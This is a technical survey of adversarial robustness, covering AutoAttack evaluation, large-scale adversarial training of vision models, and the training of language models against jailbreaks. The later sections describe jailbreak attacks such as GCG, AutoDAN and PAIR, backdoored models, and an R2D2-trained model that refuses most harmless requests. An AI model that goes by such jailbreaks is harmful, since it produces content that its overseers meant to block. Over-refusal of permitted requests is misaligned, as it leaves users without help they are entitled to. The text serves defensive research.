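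Auto-PGD's average gains are modest, however. It lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points more on cross-entropy and 1.9 points more on the DLR loss than the fixed-step version that was most often strongest. Its main advantage is that users don't have to tune the step size for each new network. On most of the networks where Auto-PGD did worse, steps of 2ε worked best, which usually indicates masked gradients.

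### The DLR loss

The score ratio that did so much better than cross-entropy in the 2020 re-test is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). Let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ be the three largest logits in descending order. Then

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

With logits of 10 for the correct class and 8 and 5 for the next two, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Adding 50 to every logit leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both by 100, so the loss stays at −0.4. Neither change affects the predicted label. The plain margin loss, like cross-entropy, changes with scale, but it has no softmax to push the gradient to zero.

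The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive for a misclassified one. The denominator directs the attack towards a single rival class. In the example, raising the runner-up from 8 to 9 increases the loss from −0.4 to −0.2, but raising the third logit from 5 to 6 decreases it to −0.5. Cross-entropy would rise in both cases, although only the first change brings the image closer to being misclassified.

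To aim at a particular class t, Croce and Hein use

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The targeted loss needs a different denominator because, with the old one, the loss for a third-ranked target class would be −1 however the logits moved, and its gradient would be zero. The untargeted loss needs at least three classes and the targeted loss at least four, so neither works for a two-class problem.

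The untargeted DLR loss isn't reliably better than cross-entropy on ordinary adversarially trained networks, so switching to it may not strengthen an evaluation. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, untargeted DLR with five restarts left 46.0% accuracy, about a point more than a single cross-entropy run. Adding targets improved DLR on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

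### What AutoAttack runs

AutoAttack's four attacks run with fixed settings, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds.

- **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy** runs once for 100 steps.
- **Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss** runs for 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image.
- **FAB**, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target as flat and moves towards it, again for 100 steps against each of nine targets.
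- **Square Attack** changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image that survives every attack requires at least 1,900 gradient computations and another 5,000 forward passes. For a CIFAR-10 network with 50% robust accuracy, the gradient attacks on the surviving images alone take about as many passes as 17 epochs of ten-step PGD training. Nine target classes cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of the 999 on ImageNet. Covering all 999 is hardly practical, since Qin and colleagues estimate that looping over 1,000 labels could take several days on 50 GPUs.

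How much each attack contributes depends on the network. The table gives the accuracy that each one left in Croce and Hein's tests.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| FGSM-RS, CIFAR-10 | 45.9% | 43.2% | 43.7% | 53.3% | 43.2% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
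| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Level-set training, MNIST | 99.1% | 94.2% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

On the first two networks, adding the other three attacks to targeted DLR lowered the result by only 0.01 points. On the third, all four attacks together did almost two points better than the best single attack, so they must have broken different images. FAB and Square Attack did badly on the fourth, where either one alone would have made the network look robust. Targeted DLR was the most dependable single attack, never more than 12 points behind the best one, while cross-entropy was once 89 points behind.

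Researchers short of compute often trim the evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB as ineffective on the networks it tests, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses a fixed quarter of the test images. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points above the published ones. A trimmed evaluation like this is good enough for choosing between checkpoints, but the final number should come from the full evaluation. A quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set has a sampling error of about one point, so the 0.5-point difference is weak evidence of how much the missing attacks would have lowered accuracy.

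RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, ranks entries by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which is still its standard tool according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, selected ten CIFAR-10 entries from the leaderboard, with accuracies ranging from 43.2% for FGSM-RS to 70.7% for a 2023 model. Every entry faces the same attack at the same radius, so a new result obtained with the default settings is directly comparable.

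### Randomised networks and adaptive attacks

A network that makes random choices at test time needs a modified procedure. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at the same point before each Auto-PGD step, so a 100-step run takes 2,000 gradients. For Square Attack, they keep a change only if it helps on average over 20 forward passes, and they cut the run to 1,000 iterations to limit computation.

Cross-entropy was the best loss for attacking these randomised networks. It keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class after the label has changed, so a random fluctuation is less likely to restore the right answer. FAB stops at the decision boundary, where a fluctuation can more easily restore it. On one randomised classifier, accuracy under attack was 11.7% for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 15.9% with the DLR loss and 63.1% for FAB.

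If a network's predictions are random, it is unfair to count an image as broken after any single error. A network that mislabels an image 5% of the time, whatever the perturbation, has a 92% chance of making at least one error in 50 checks. The tester should choose a perturbation using one set of runs, then measure accuracy under that perturbation using new runs. Croce and Hein report the average over five runs.

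No fixed set of attacks can anticipate every defence, and Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence, like the one that broke thermometer encoding. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the 2019 guidelines in which Carlini and colleagues recommend using adaptive attacks, using a diverse set of attacks and checking that the attacks have converged. AutoAttack helps with diversity and convergence. For a standard network trained with PGD there is little to adapt to, but a defence with an input filter, a detector or random layers needs its own attack even if it scores well against AutoAttack.

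Croce and Hein also warn people who write adaptive attacks that some papers that tried to follow the guidelines still overestimated their robustness. Bugs weaken adaptive attacks just as they weaken other attacks, so researchers should report adaptive attack results alongside AutoAttack's, not instead of them.

### Smallest-perturbation attacks

Recent criticism of AutoAttack concerns its single radius and fixed amount of computation as much as its strength. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) proposes attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's predicted label. One run of such an attack gives the model's accuracy at every radius. If the smallest perturbations found for four images are 3, 6, 9 and 12 pixel units, accuracy is 75% at a radius of 4, 50% at 8 and 25% at 10.

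They assembled sets of these attacks for limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, counting each forward and each backward pass as one query. They chose the attacks with a greedy procedure on 17 networks and tested the resulting sets on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. They scored an attack by how close its accuracy curve came to the best curve from their whole pool, where a score of 100% means it matched that curve. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, an earlier benchmark that ranks individual attacks on the same principle.

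With 12,000 queries, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks under the ℓ∞ limit and on 12 under the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ∞ differences are tiny, with AutoAttack scoring between 98.3% and 99.7% and the new sets between 99.1% and 99.9%. Scionis and colleagues also had to interpolate AutoAttack's curve from ten radii, which could explain part of the gap, and the reference curve comes from their own pool of attacks. For ordinary ℓ∞ tests, these results suggest that AutoAttack is close to the best known attacks and give little reason to abandon it.

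In the new ℓ∞ set, 7,500 of the 12,000 queries went to an adapted Auto-PGD, which shrinks the radius after each success and enlarges it otherwise. Nearly all of its extra runs were random restarts, and only 100 queries went to targeted runs. AutoAttack instead uses nine targets and no restarts, so a tester with spare compute could reasonably add restarts to it.

Anyone who doesn't know the exact radius that matters in practice should report accuracy at several. Scionis and colleagues found that changing the radius moved all ten ImageNet networks by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking. Only one pair of ℓ∞ curves crossed above the usual radius, so most of the reordering presumably happens at smaller radii, where clean accuracy has more influence on the ranking.

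Other objections matter less here. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes earlier complaints that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results vary with image resolution. If the threat model allows every perturbation within the radius, ease of detection matters only when the defence includes a detector, which the attack must then fool as well. If AutoAttack is too slow, *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points to Minimum-Margin Attack, which aims for reliable estimates with much less computation.

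### Warning signs

Some results are impossible for an attack that works properly, whatever the network. They indicate a bug, poor settings or masked gradients.

| Sign | Why a working attack can't produce it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One step breaks more images than many steps | A multi-step attack could take the same step and keep it | Score every step; repeat the step-size sweep |
| An attack without gradients beats one with them | An attacker who knows the weights can also run the first attack | Look for masked gradients; write an adaptive attack |
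| Accuracy stays above zero at a radius of 1 (on the 0-to-1 scale) | The attacker can replace the image with any other | Check the units, the clipping and the gradients |
| Accuracy rises with the radius | The larger cube contains the smaller one | Start from the perturbations found at the smaller radius |

The test at a radius of 1 applies to every network except one that gives every image the same label. A radius of 0.5 works almost as well, because every image can become the same grey, so accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Either test takes minutes and is worth running first.

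The second sign is more serious when the gap is larger. In Croce and Hein's re-test, Square Attack matched or beat both Auto-PGD attacks on all nine MNIST networks, usually by between half a point and six points. These included networks from ordinary PGD training, whose thresholding filters leave flat regions where gradients are uninformative. It is therefore enough to report the lower number when the gap is small, but a large gap is a reason to investigate the defence. *Auto-ART* uses a discrepancy of 0.15 as the warning threshold in its automatic pre-screening. It also applies a single threshold of 0.1 to FOSC, the convergence measure, although FOSC values aren't comparable between networks.

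Other signs are only suggestive. If accuracy under a cross-entropy attack and accuracy under a targeted margin loss attack differ by much more than the few points usual for PGD-trained networks, the gradient of one loss has probably failed. Perturbations that look like random noise are another sign, which Qin and colleagues describe as common with obfuscated gradients. They saw such perturbations for a network trained with two-step PGD, whose accuracy fell to 0% under their strongest attack. A network trained with two-step LLR kept 44.5% under the same attack.

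The loss curve of an attack can be misleading. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a single-author study from August 2026, trained two versions of a small network on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), one at a radius of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Under 20-step PGD with three restarts at a test radius of 0.2, their accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%, respectively, but their average losses at the end of an attack were close, at 0.388 and 0.440. The paper concludes that loss curves don't reveal robustness.

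The similar losses are unsurprising because the paper measured them at a radius of 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust, with accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%. The study does show that an attack appearing to work at one radius is no evidence that it will work at a larger one.

Its figures on gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradients at successive attack steps, are more useful. At the first step, alignment averaged 0.76 for the network trained at radius 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, although the abstract calls the patterns similar. The network trained at 0.1 fails at the larger radius, so treating steady gradients as evidence of robustness would have been misleading here.

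The paper recommends recording the step at which each image first fails, and reports that this separated the networks clearly. But the recording was done at a radius of 0.1, where about 85% and 89% of the networks' correctly labelled images survived the full test, so it can't have separated them by much. Failure times are still worth saving, because many first failures near the last step mean that the attack needs more steps.

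## The same attack in training large vision and language models

On CIFAR-10, using ten attack steps instead of two adds hours to training. For a network with a billion parameters and more than a billion training images, even a second step adds a lot of compute. PGD is also harder to apply to language models because their input is text, and a word can't change by a small amount such as 8/255 the way a pixel value can.

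### Vision transformers on ImageNet

The ImageNet networks in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* became more robust to single-step attacks. Later work used vision transformers, which split an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and process each patch as a token.

Vision transformers were hard to train this way at first. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of architectures and training techniques, found that a mid-sized transformer did not converge under ordinary PGD training with the heavy data augmentation that suits transformers on clean images, though it did train with a half-adversarial scheme at a radius of only 0.5/255. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) concluded that weaker augmentation works much better, probably because the attack already makes the images hard to fit. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023)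 got significantly more robust networks from small changes to the architecture, most notably replacing the layer that cuts the image into patches with a few convolutions.

By 2023 the best ImageNet networks reached just under 60% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation radius of 4/255. Their training usually used two or three attack steps, and the largest network had about 200 million parameters.

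### AdvXL

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained models with up to a billion parameters. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied robust overfitting.) Their method, AdvXL, first pre-trains the model at length on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, using one attack step of 4/255. It then fine-tunes the model briefly on images of 224 by 224 pixels, using three steps of 4/255. Shrinking the images reduces the number of patches from 196 to 49, which cuts the computation by about three quarters.

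They varied the attack in each stage separately, using a mid-sized transformer on ImageNet. The test was PGD with 20 steps of 1/255.

| Stage varied | Attack in that stage | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1 step of 4/255 | 1.0 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Pre-training | 2 steps of 3/255 | 1.5 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| Pre-training | 3 steps of 3/255 | 2.0 | 71.8% | 52.5% |
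| Fine-tuning | 1 step of 4/255 | 1.0 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 steps of 4/255 | 1.5 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 3 steps of 4/255 | 2.0 | 73.0% | 52.5% |

Extra PGD steps did not help in pre-training, but they added 1.9 points in fine-tuning, nearly all from the second step. This fits the earlier finding that weak attacks are enough early in training.

Without fine-tuning, the same network scored only 39.3%, so fine-tuning added 13.2 points. Fine-tuning with a single-step attack already reached 50.6%, so about 11 of those points must come from the return to full-size images or from more training, rather than from the stronger attack.

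AdvXL used the saved computation to train larger networks on more data. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so it uses a contrastive loss, which is low when the network places an image close to its own caption and far from the other captions in the batch. A frozen text encoder turns the captions into vectors, and the attack perturbs the image to raise this loss.

| Network | Training images | Images seen in pre-training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
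|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 256 million | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 million | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-L | Plus ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | Plus ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L | Plus LAION-400M, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | Plus DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

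Increasing model size alone soon stopped helping. Trained only on ImageNet, ViT-H reached 54.8%, slightly below the smaller ViT-L, even though ViT-H's pre-training attack took two steps. The additional data probably also limits robust overfitting. In the last row, the network trains on each image about four times in pre-training, compared with 200 times in the first, so it has less opportunity to memorise them.

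The largest AdvXL network, trained with two attack steps in pre-training and three in fine-tuning, scored 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The previous best AutoAttack accuracy was 59.6%, from a network trained with about a fifteenth of the compute, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether AdvXL's attack settings are better than the older ones at equal compute. It does show that networks can become much more robust even when almost all of their training uses one or two steps, at least at this small radius.

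Progress since then looks slower. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained on generated images and reached 71.54%. AdvXL's score comes from 5,000 images and has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a half-point lead over it is too small to matter. Wu and colleagues also saw the loss oscillate during training, which caused overfitting that they had to counteract. Synthetic data may also inflate such scores. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that the test images most similar to synthetic training images benefit most. Training on as little as the most similar 1% gave robustness comparable to training on the full set.

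### CLIP image encoders

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Many models that answer questions about pictures reuse the image encoder and inherit any weakness it has to small perturbations. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to attack the image input of two undefended models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Both lost accuracy. LLaVA-1.5 was more accurate on clean images but lost more accuracy under attack.

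Retraining CLIP from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the usual approach is to fine-tune the image encoder adversarially. TeCoA, an early method, does this with labels. It compares the image's vector with the text vectors of the class names, and the attack raises the resulting cross-entropy loss. But the fine-tuned encoder can drift from the original, so a model built on it may need retraining.

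*Robust CLIP* (2024) proposes FARE, which needs neither labels nor the text encoder. If φ is the encoder in training and φ_orig a frozen copy of the original, FARE minimises

max over δ in S of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_orig(x)‖²

PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the new encoder's output vector furthest from the original encoder's vector for the clean image, and training reduces that distance. If the loss reaches zero, the new encoder also produces the same vectors as the original on clean images, so it can replace the original without further changes.

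Like the TRADES loss, this loss needs a random start because its gradient at the clean image is zero before the first update, when the two encoders are identical. Without a random start, the attack would not move the image, and the weights would never change. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, so TeCoA could start from the clean image.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares image encoders inside a model that handles both images and text. On one benchmark, the model scored 75.5 on clean images and 28.4 under attack at radius 4/255 with the ordinary CLIP encoder. It scored 67.1 and 40.9 with a FARE encoder, which was fine-tuned at radius 4/255, and 65.8 and 51.2 with an AdvXL encoder, which was adversarially trained on a huge dataset. AdvXL gave more robustness than FARE for a similar drop in clean score, but its training took far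 more compute.

The results at 8/255 call for more caution because the ordinary encoder scored 26.3 in one test and zero in another. The attack in the first test was evidently much too weak for that encoder, and the other encoders' scores in that test may also be too high.

### Perturbing the embeddings of a language model

The attacks that matter for a chat model are texts that get it to answer requests it should refuse. One way to train against them is to search for them during training. R2D2, an adversarial training method from 2024, does this with GCG, an attack that looks for a string of tokens to append to the request. GCG can't move from one token to another in small steps, so it has to try many substitutions. Even the shortened version of GCG that R2D2 uses takes 2,565 forward and five backward passes per example.

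Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the embeddings instead. A language model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and these vectors can change by any amount. For a harmful request x and a harmful reply ŷ, the attack repeats

δ ← δ + α · sign(gradient of log P(ŷ | x + δ) with respect to δ)

The change to each token's embedding must stay inside an ℓ2 ball whose radius ε is set relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. The attack is targeted, since it raises the probability of one particular reply. It takes ten steps, each with one forward and one backward pass.

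In an ℓ2 ball, a step along the gradient gives a larger linearised gain than a sign step of the same length. If the gradient's entries were normally distributed, the sign step would achieve about 80% of that gain. The difference is modest, but unlike for images, α and ε are not directly comparable. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, a sign step of α has a Euclidean length of 64α.

Training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely, both under the perturbation. Two versions differ in how they stop the model from refusing everything:

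- **CAT** adds ordinary conversations to the training data, seven for every harmful request.
- **CAPO** needs no such data. It measures how far training has shifted the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful reply, relative to the original model, and penalises the squared distance between this shift and a target of 1/(2β). At β = 0.25 the target is 2, and overshooting it costs as much as falling short.

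The table gives each attack's success rate on 40 harmful requests and the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. AutoDAN and PAIR are automated attacks that write more natural text than GCG does.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
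| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, continuous training | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |

Robustness to continuous attacks carried over to discrete ones, though unevenly. PAIR still succeeded on most requests against Mistral and was as effective as before against Phi-3 with CAT. The samples are also small. Zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

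The attack made the difference. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning without it, GCG's success rate changed by at most 2.5 points, or one request. They also ran the embedding attack without a radius limit, and it broke every model. This test is equivalent to attacking an image network at a radius of 1, and its outcome suggests that masked gradients did not cause the results.

R2D2 took at least 299 times as many passes in total. It blocked GCG completely but left the model answering fewer than half of the harmless requests. This problem did not show up on standard benchmarks. The R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 60.3% for the original Zephyr. MMLU normally runs without the chat format, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and the model refuses mainly with that format. The harmless requests also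 had the same grammatical style as the harmful training requests, so the model had apparently learned to refuse that style. A better test for this problem is to count refusals in chat format, on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

### Why robustness carries over to text

For images, the PGD perturbations in training and the test attacks come from the same cube. But in language models, replacing a token usually moves its embedding much further than ε, and GCG adds tokens that weren't in the training prompt. The radius is therefore a training setting chosen for its results rather than a description of what an attacker may do.

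*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why training against perturbations in embedding space also helps against attacks on the input. For a simplified, linear transformer, it proves a bound on the error under input attacks, and the bound falls as the training radius in embedding space grows. The paper also uses the theory to motivate an extra regularisation term, which it tests on six language models against six attacks. Real transformers are not linear, so the result makes the transfer plausible but does not predict its size.

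Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what such a correlation yields with four data points. The correlation supports using embedding attacks as a quick check during development, but not as a replacement for discrete attacks in the final test.

Their evidence on the radius is inconsistent. The main text says that a larger radius gives more robustness and less usefulness, but the appendix describes the opposite trend for the same experiment. The radius for CAT on Gemma and Phi-3 is also given as 0.1 in the main text and 0.3 in the appendix. Anyone reusing these settings should run their own sweep.

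### Perturbing the hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations of a hidden layer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that hidden layers represent concepts more compactly than the input does, so a small change there can trigger a failure that would be hard to find by searching over inputs. They assume an attacker who has no access to these layers.

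Their attack is PGD on the ordinary training loss, with a limit on the norm of the perturbation. Activations have no fixed range like the 0 to 255 of pixel values, so they clip each perturbed activation to the range of unperturbed activations in the batch.

On ImageNet, they compared LAT with input-space adversarial training, using 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on. They measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy, and LAT's improvement was 68% greater. For a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%. In some configurations, both methods made a language model with a planted backdoor respond more strongly to its trigger.

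Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. Let r be a harmful reply and c a refusal. The attack looks for perturbations that minimise

−log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(c | x, δ))

and training minimises the same expression with r and c exchanged. The perturbation applies to four layers spread through the network, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and only at the positions of the prompt. A further loss term on harmless conversations, with no attack, preserves the model's other abilities. The untargeted version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

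Xhonneux and colleagues had tried the log(1 − P) form for pushing down the harmful reply and found it considerably worse than log P. Once the harmful reply is unlikely, log P gives a stronger push. At a probability of 1%, −log(1 − P) is only 0.01 and can fall no further than zero, while log P can keep falling without limit. CAT therefore needs a cut-off to stop the log P term from dominating training. Other differences between the two methods probably explain why each group preferred its own form.

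The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B. Refusal training uses the same pairs of replies without an attack. The last column shows refusal training combined with embedding and latent attacks.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| AutoPrompt success | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
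| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement against GCG and AutoPrompt, which also searches over tokens. Adding the attacks helped most against PAIR, where refusal training alone did worse than no training. The attacks lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points and caused almost no additional refusals. On Llama-2-7B, the combined method answered 96.2% of harmless requests, compared with 97.6% for the original model and 93.8% for R2D2. It took nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many.

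Targeted LAT also weakened backdoors without requiring knowledge of their triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five models with planted backdoors and scored the replies with a reward model trained to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. When the trigger was present, ordinary preference training raised the score little or not at all in most cases, but adding LAT raised it sharply in all five.

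*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some discrete attacks to continuous training and takes about as long to run. This addresses the most obvious gap in embedding training, the attacks it fails to stop. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to reduce computation further by training only small low-rank changes to the model. Xhonneux et al. and Sheshadri et al. tested only models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so their results don't show how the methods behave on much larger ones.

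### The step size and the start

Studies of large models rarely examine the settings that matter so much on CIFAR-10. AdvXL changed the step size only together with the number of steps, and doesn't report whether the attack starts at a random point. Its pre-training attack takes one step of 4/255 at a radius of 4/255, which is FGSM-RS with a short step if the start is random and plain FGSM if it isn't. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet result in favour of FGSM at this radius comes from a much smaller network, so it doesn't settle which is better for AdvXL.

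For language models, Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius and β, but they don't report a sweep over step sizes or say where the attack starts. Sheshadri and colleagues swept the radius and tried different layers. In their methods sections, both they and Casper and colleagues specify PGD but not the form of the step or the starting point.

Results about random starts in a cube may not apply to an ℓ2 ball. In a cube, each coordinate of a uniform random start is on average halfway to its limit. In a ball with 4,096 dimensions, almost all of the volume is near the surface, so a uniform random start lies almost a full radius from the centre, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the gradient. One normalised gradient step of length ε from there, followed by projection, achieves about 71% of the gain available from the centre. A step of 2ε achieves 89%, whereas in a cube it achieves all of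 the gain.

The start should therefore matter most when the attack has a single step. Xhonneux and colleagues tried a one-step version of CAPO on Gemma. It reduced GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version, but benchmark scores fell slightly more than with ten steps. The ten-point difference is four requests, so the two models are about equally robust by this test. However, they ran only GCG on the one-step model, which doesn't show whether it still resists a multi-step embedding attack. Running the ten-step attack on held-out prompts after each epoch would reveal catastrophic overfitting, and at 20 passes per prompt it would add little compute to training.
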